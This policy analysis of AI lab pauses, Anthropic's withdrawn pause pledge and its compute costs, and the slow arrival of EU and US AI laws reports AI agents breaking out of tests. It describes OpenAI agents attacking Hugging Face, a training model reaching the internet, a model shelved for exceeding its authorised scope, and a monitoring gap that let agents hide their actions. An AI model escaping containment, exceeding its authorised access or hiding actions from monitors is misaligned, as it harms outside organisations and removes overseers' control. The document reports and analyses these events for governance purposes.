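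The same article is also evidence against the strongest version of Apollo's argument, in which the chance to intervene passes unnoticed. Employees talk to journalists, and the labs advertise what their internal models can do. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Outsiders therefore know that these models exist and roughly how strong they are, but much less about what the labs use them for and what has gone wrong.

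At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a requirement that would apply before release. Labs would have to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the two want to base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. The figures OpenAI published come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

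### The pauses, and how the September one ended

OpenAI stopped the cyberattack tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

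OpenAI also wants its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

A month later, on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate shortly afterwards, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The response was much better than in June and July, though the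 shutdown still took much longer than the August rules implied. IT之家 reports that by November OpenAI had built a control that can stop research work within 35 seconds of an order. The control still depends on someone giving that order, which nobody did on 27 June.

OpenAI responded to the September incident by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it will not resume training the model that got out. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and intends to do so until it thinks its safeguards are good enough, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

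OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after the pause ended. This delay was twice as long as the pause itself. In mid-October, a legislator could still have mistakenly thought that the pause was giving Congress extra time.

On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

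OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. At the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI was still naming GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time.

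### Outside pressure or OpenAI's own decision?

OpenAI presents the pauses as its own safety decisions. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by stopping training, and had to choose without knowing whether other labs were as careful. There is no sign that a court or an agency ordered any of the pauses. In September, OpenAI's own monitors caught the model, and the company acted before the public knew. Anthropic says its six-week delay to training was unrelated to any security incident, so a lab may sometimes slow down without a scandal.

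OpenAI's behaviour earlier in the summer suggests that outsiders mattered more than this account implies. While only its own employees knew that agents were breaking out, OpenAI let the tests continue in June and restarted them within two days in July. Once Hugging Face knew too, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models within days. The agents had done far more harm by then, which may partly explain the stronger response. But OpenAI also could no longer keep the matter private, and had to answer to a victim and the press.

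The evidence suggests that outside discovery prompted the July shutdown and that the shutdown led to the August slowdown. The September pause looks more like OpenAI's own choice, although California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the company the same month. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, so none of the pauses was a correction in the strict sense.

The effect of political pressure is clearer in the access OpenAI now gives outsiders. In November it agreed to give four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, extensive access to its internal models and systems. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the arrangement supports its commitments under the White House accord of September. The evaluators should learn of problems much sooner than outsiders did in July, but the arrangement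 is voluntary and OpenAI could presumably end it.

Officials in Washington and Australia have also opened inquiries, while Bonta has gone to court. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to Xinhua, his complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. If that is right, an official with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had published. Under the memorandum of October 2025, Bonta could already question the company's senior executives every quarter, but he would have had to know there was something to ask about.

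OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point, given what Anthropic and Google have disclosed, but it isn't much of a defence and could equally be a reason to investigate the other labs.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, broad grounds that long predate AI. The law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its corporation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the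 alleged violations.

His request for court orders to stop the alleged practices is the part of the suit that could change OpenAI's course. Those orders could cover how OpenAI tests models it never releases. But he first has to win, or persuade a judge to act before the trial. If the suit takes half as long as Musk's did, a verdict will come in autumn 2027, and by then OpenAI may be testing models it has not yet begun to train.

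## Anthropic's pledge to pause, its withdrawal, and the money committed since

OpenAI's managers decided for themselves when to stop training in 2026 and when to resume. Anthropic had tried to set the conditions for a pause in advance, publicly promising in September 2023 to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and has since sold shares to the public and committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

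### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model at each level would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A later version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

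The pledge covered training, which the export order of June 2026 did not cover. But no outsider could enforce the pledge. Staff and customers could complain or leave if Anthropic broke it, and Anthropic could always rewrite it.

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a roadmap of planned safety work and on published risk reports, with some outside review. It includes a section of "Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

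Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The argument for looking at competitors first is that if the most careful lab stops alone, less careful labs decide how AI develops. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause require several well-resourced labs to join. Lawfare also points out a weakness in this reasoning, which is that every lab may believe it is the careful one and so have a reason to continue. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

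Critics replied that a company that can always excuse itself hasn't promised anything. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* compares Anthropic to a pilot who alone judges whether the plane is fit to take off, while a rival is already in the air. In June Anthropic said it would slow down if its rivals did the same, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

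Anthropic's later actions make the criticism look too harsh. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. So Anthropic began delaying its best model in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. Outsiders were still worse off, because no rule required the delay, which made it hard to predict and easy to end. The policy also became less stable, with four more revisions by 8 July, compared with three in the 29 months before version 3.0.

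### Cheap to make, expensive to keep

A company gives up almost nothing when it promises to pause. The sacrifice comes when a pause is due, and by then the company may be many times larger. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, roughly three times as much as in 2024. Six months of computing in 2024 therefore cost it about $1.2 billion. Investors valued the company at around $20 billion that year and, counting unvested employee shares, at about $2 trillion in November 2026.

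If Anthropic broke its word, it would mainly lose goodwill among customers and recruits. That loss probably grew too, but it is hard to believe it grew a hundredfold. A voluntary pledge is therefore most likely to fail when it first matters, because the models dangerous enough to require a pause are also the ones worth the most money. Anyone who wanted the pledge to hold needed to attach a heavy penalty to breaking it while Anthropic was still small. For example, an early investor could have asked for such a penalty as a condition of funding, or a legislature could have written one into law.

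Anthropic's computing deals gave some warning that its pledge to pause was becoming expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. The deals must have begun around autumn 2025, several months before Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026. However, its large payment obligations to Google and Amazon only started in April and May, so they can't explain much of the withdrawal, though managers may already have been negotiating them. They matter more for whether Anthropic could now afford to reinstate the pledge.

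### What a six-month pause would cost

Reuters reported on 29 September, from a confidential draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade (carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? | Period |
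| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | $161.2 billion | Mostly not | Not given |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No, it pays for any shortfall | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly yes, with 90 days' notice | Through 2029 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract | November 2026 to May 2033 |
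| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not given | Not given |

The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $413.7 billion, which accounts for the 80%. Suppose that these payments fall evenly over ten years and that every computer stands idle during a pause of six months. Anthropic would then pay about $21 billion for computing it didn't use:

$\frac{518 \times 0.8}{10} \times \frac{6}{12} \approx 20.7 \text{ billion dollars}$

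That is about 17 times its computing bill for six months of 2024.

The spending probably won't be spread evenly, because suppliers will deliver much of the equipment later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, or about $52 billion for six months. The total has also risen, to $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays Fortune. If all of that were fixed and spread evenly over 19 years, six months would cost about $24 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the published totals use different definitions, so none of these figures is precise.

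The assumption that the computers would stand idle during a pause is even weaker. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use, and the company says customers wanted more than it could supply. If it stopped training, it could sell some of the freed capacity or use it for safety research, so a pause might waste very little money at first. The larger danger for Anthropic is that competitors would release better models and its customers would leave, while it still had to pay for the computers.

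Anthropic could probably survive a six-month pause, but perhaps not one lasting several years. According to UA.News, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about seven times the $21 billion.

One of Anthropic's contracts directly penalises slow growth. The company can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom at 9% interest. If its revenue misses agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes can be converted into shares at 15% below the market price. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. A board considering a long pause would have to account for the added interest and for existing shareholders owning less of the company.

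### Who could order a pause

Apart from its managers, Anthropic's directors are the people best placed to order a pause. Since 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has had the right to choose some of the directors. Anthropic created the trust to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The number of directors the trustees could elect and remove was to grow to a majority of the board.

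The Trust acts slowly and indirectly. Its trustees can't halt a training run themselves. They have to find directors willing to do it, and those directors need accurate information and a chief executive, either the current one or a successor, who will carry out the order. Once in office, the directors they appoint face the same bills and competitors as the rest of the board.

The arrangement Anthropic described in 2023 also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic meant this as a safeguard in case the Trust worked badly, but shareholders could also use it against trustees who did the job Anthropic had appointed them to do.

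Reuters reports that the draft prospectus for Anthropic's share sale gave a new company, owned by the seven founders, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, including the election of some directors. The founders, who include Amodei, decide by majority how to vote the share, so four of them can control it. If the share also counts in votes on the Trust, outside investors can't abolish the Trust without the founders. That would protect the trustees from outside investors but weaken them against the founders, whose decisions they may one day need to correct.

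Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom bought another $26 billion of shares privately. All four sell Anthropic computing or chips, so they would have reasons to dislike a long pause, both as shareholders and as suppliers.

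Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its mission ahead of profit. But shareholders can sell, and if a pause drove the share price down, raising money would cost Anthropic more and the shares it uses to pay staff would lose value. The listing made thousands of employees millionaires on paper, and Anthropic's employees can now check every day what a decision by their board has cost them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, its employees had a single pending share sale to worry about.

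Some of them may care more about safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* notes that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their financial motive. On the day of the listing, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, joined protesters outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself.

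### Slowing down without an order

Anthropic has slowed down several times since it withdrew its pledge. In summer 2026, after its models broke into outside systems during tests, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

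On 30 November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it had also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, which is the kind of restraint outsiders find hardest to impose.

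Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The blog also notes that Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the share sale. Yet it gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. A stock-market listing may therefore help outsiders check what a lab says, though it also gives the lab new reasons to hurry.

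Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay, but they clearly didn't punish it much.

It is also unclear how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Six weeks of better security could still be worthwhile if they prevent a theft of the weights, which nobody could reverse.

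*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four new Gemini models since mid-October. Anthropic can evidently slow itself by weeks despite its fixed costs and new shareholders, but there is no evidence yet that it would do so for as long as it might take to solve a serious problem.

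### Asking to be bound

In two essays, Amodei tries to have someone else set the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), he proposed that labs give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

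Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed that it could build AI safely. This resembles the old pledge, except that the trigger is now the managers' belief rather than a written standard.

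His most specific proposal, the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help develop the next, is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety and security work.

Normally a regulator has to notice a danger and act before a lab moves on. Under the proposed mandatory wait, the lab would have to hold off while the regulator investigates, as OpenAI had to when two attorneys general reviewed its restructuring. Two or three months should be enough to test a model and order a halt, provided the agency already has the staff and the legal power, but not enough for Congress to write a law in response to the test results.

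The proposal has gaps, though. A lab could keep using its previous model for research during the wait, or release many small improvements and claim that none was significant. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as safety research. In Lifland's model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, under the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

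For now the labs have only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

A contract would be firmer than an accord, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose one. They distinguish an evaluator, who can only look and warn, from a supervisor, who can order a stop. A supervisor needs funding that the lab doesn't control, a fixed series of steps for escalating a concern, and the authority to halt particular acts, such as starting a very large training run. The authors say that no lab has yet described who outside the company could stop anything. (Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions,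 so they have an interest in the subject.)

They concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A lab facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a country where the contract doesn't apply. To deter labs from leaving, they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with labs that accept supervision. They also suggest that the power to halt should take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, so that the first to sign don't fall behind. Neither measure would stop a lab that is determined to leave, and they think stopping one requires a statute.

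### Who would benefit from new rules

David Sacks, the White House adviser, opposes Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" that would favour large companies. In the Freedom Bunker article, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, similarly expects the incumbents to write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

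The objection has some force against audits and embedded evaluators, because their costs are largely fixed. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would burden the lab with the most capable new model and would not affect a start-up far behind the frontier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness, even when they have followed the rules. A company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. Still, the details of a bill matter more than an essay, and the labs will have many more lobbyists than their critics when Congress works them out.

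Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until January 2025, has argued for starting with existing laws. In a May 2023 New York Times essay, she wrote that AI companies were not exempt from the rules against fraud, collusion and monopoly, and that regulators should enforce them. Her approach gives incumbents no new rules to shape, and it saves time because an agency can begin an investigation without waiting for Congress. California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance suit against OpenAI shows how far a prosecutor can try to stretch existing laws.

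But those laws deal mainly with how a company treats its customers and competitors. None of them clearly lets an official stop a lab from using a new model for its own research, or make it wait 60 days first. Competitors who agree to slow down could even be breaking the laws against collusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June, a day before Anthropic called for the option of a pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules and that private companies shouldn't do so alone.

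## How long laws take: the EU AI Act and the American state laws

Officials will probably need a new law before they can halt a lab's internal research. The European Union and several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none gives anyone a clear power to stop a training run. The EU took 63 months to get from its first proposal to the day it could penalise a frontier developer. California passed a much weaker law and had it in force within 12 months.

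### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on a text. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, for example in screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. It had no rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many tasks. The governments added such rules to their version in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, though they had been discussing the idea for about a year.

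| Stage | Date | Months since the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
| Governments add general-purpose models | December 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament and governments agree on the main rules | December 2023 | 12 |
| The Act enters into force, after final votes that spring | August 2024 | 8 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 12 |
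| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 |

The last 24 of the 63 months came after the Act became law. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that companies had a year to prepare, then a second year in which they had duties but the Commission couldn't investigate or fine them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face near the end of that second year, and the Commission gained those powers 20 days after the attack ended.

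The lead time is 44 months if counted from December 2022. This is probably the fairer figure for frontier models, because the law the EU worked on for the first 19 months was not about them.

METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of how much AI changed in the meantime. Over 63 months, the horizon would double nine times if it doubled every seven months, and about sixteen times if it doubled every four. The pace picked up around 2024, so the actual number of doublings is probably near twelve. The 44 months since December 2022 would contain about six doublings at the slower pace and eleven at the faster one.

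This doesn't mean the Act is twelve doublings out of date, because legislators can rewrite a bill while they negotiate, as they did when they added general-purpose models. A duty to report serious incidents also works equally well whether a model can handle a one-minute task or a week's work. Twelve doublings on METR's test tasks also don't make a model 4,096 times as dangerous. The number of doublings matters more for details that legislators fix early, such as a numerical threshold, and it shows how far the labs could go before anyone could enforce the rules.

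### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office, which handles general-purpose models, can also demand corrective steps (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). AP reported that the office was hiring 38 more people for this work (2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

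The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after it gained the power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of use. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data.

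OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

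The companies may have a good legal answer, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the labs' tests. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so if the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the attack.

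The Commission could still threaten to take a lab's released products off the European market, which might persuade the lab to change how it tests unreleased ones. But the lab could refuse, give up its European customers, and keep training in California.

By late November the Commission had asked questions but had announced no fine or restriction under these powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the Commission's actions in its first half-year will probably shape enforcement for years. An open letter described by Uuk urges EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Four months is still early for an investigation, but the labs can keep training while the Commission reviews their answers, whereas OpenAI's restructuring had to wait for Delaware's attorney general.

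The EU has also postponed part of the Act through a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus, in force since July 2026. It moved the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules for high-risk uses will take effect more than 79 months after the Commission proposed them, or about 20 doublings at four months each. The omnibus did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

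The omnibus took eight months from proposal to law. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. So the EU can legislate quickly when enough governments agree, though it's easier to agree on a delay or on a ban that hardly anyone opposes than on duties for the world's richest companies.

### The American states

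American states have moved faster than the EU and required less. In the table, lead time runs from a bill's introduction to the date its duties take effect, except for Illinois, where it runs from the legislature's vote.

| Law | Lead time | Doublings at 7 and at 4 months | What it requires | Could anyone stop a training run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024; vetoed that September | None, as it never took effect | Safety plans, audits, ability to shut down | Possibly, through a court |
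| California SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026, 12 months | 1.7 and 3 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports; fines | No |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027, 22 months | 3.1 and 5.5 | Much the same | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 to 2028, at least 19 months | 2.7 and 4.8 | Independent audits | No |

SB 1047, a California bill, came closest to regulating training itself. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely, including its training run, before they began training it, and it would have let the state's attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not require a shutdown capability. About 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect, enough time for three to six doublings.

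New York's bill also grew weaker before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to be close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. As in California, the governor rejected a power to stop a lab, or at least a release, that the legislature had been willing to grant.

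Newsom signed further AI bills in September 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that California will soon start designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks. Their work, like the Illinois audits, mainly shortens the time it takes to detect a problem.

State laws can also be replaced before they take effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, and no court had yet ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

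### Congress in December 2026

Congress has tried harder to stop the states from regulating AI than to regulate AI itself. A ten-year ban on state AI laws reached the Senate, which removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on many state rules (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Three years is five to nine doublings, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

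Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In November Trahan rewrote it so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute had praised the July bill but asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements are ready. Otherwise a federal law could at first leave the rules weaker than before.

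*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before internal and public use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow, or the resources the lab puts into developing its models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

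None of these bills is close to passing. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted in favour, the sponsors would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, but 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. President Trump opposes binding rules, so a strong law before 2029 probably depends on his changing his mind or on an incident that frightens his party.

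### Do early rules age badly?

Legislation is slow, which is a reason to start early, but a legislature that starts early may regulate the wrong thing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that nearly every major frontier AI law or draft rested on the assumption that labs get better models mainly by using more computing power and data in pretraining. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Such a threshold was convenient while the assumption held, because very few companies could afford the chips, officials could see who they were, and the size of a training run roughly predicted what the model could do.

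By early 2025 the assumption looked doubtful. Labs were reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and they were getting better results from models that reason for longer before answering. This reasoning uses computing power after training, which the threshold doesn't count. Caputo fears that more companies will reach the frontier by more varied routes, and that the law will then miss dangerous models or burden harmless ones. He also thinks the Act's terms are becoming outdated, because it regulates "models" while much of the risk may come from agents built on them.

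Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, apparently because nobody has found a better one.

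So far the threshold has worked better than Caputo feared, at least for identifying companies. When the Commission began enforcing the Act in August 2026, it had no trouble finding the developers it wanted to question, and the year's worst known incidents involved large labs that any sensible threshold would have covered. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold. Caputo acknowledges this but expects officials to rely on the threshold anyway, because they can't evaluate everything.

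The assumption that has aged worst is the legal one that danger begins when a developer puts a model on the market. The Act's drafters exempted the work before that point. This made sense for toys, lifts and the AI products of 2021, but it fits poorly with a model that attacks another company while its developer is still testing it. So Caputo's general warning was right, though this assumption is a better example of it than the threshold.

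The usual alternative to regulating early is to wait for the harm. Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* lists cases in which American regulators did so:

- Gold miners in California had been washing away hillsides with high-pressure water since the 1850s, and a court effectively banned the practice in 1884.
- The stock market crashed in 1929, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934.
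- Doctors identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, in the mid-19th century, and federal rules on coal dust came in 1969.

Even the quickest of these, the securities laws, took nearly five years, close to the EU's 63 months. The list is one-sided, because a columnist looking for late regulation won't mention early rules that proved pointless or harms that industries fixed themselves. But the late rules still protected people who came later. The 1969 dust limits came too late for miners who were already ill, but they protected those who started work in 1970.

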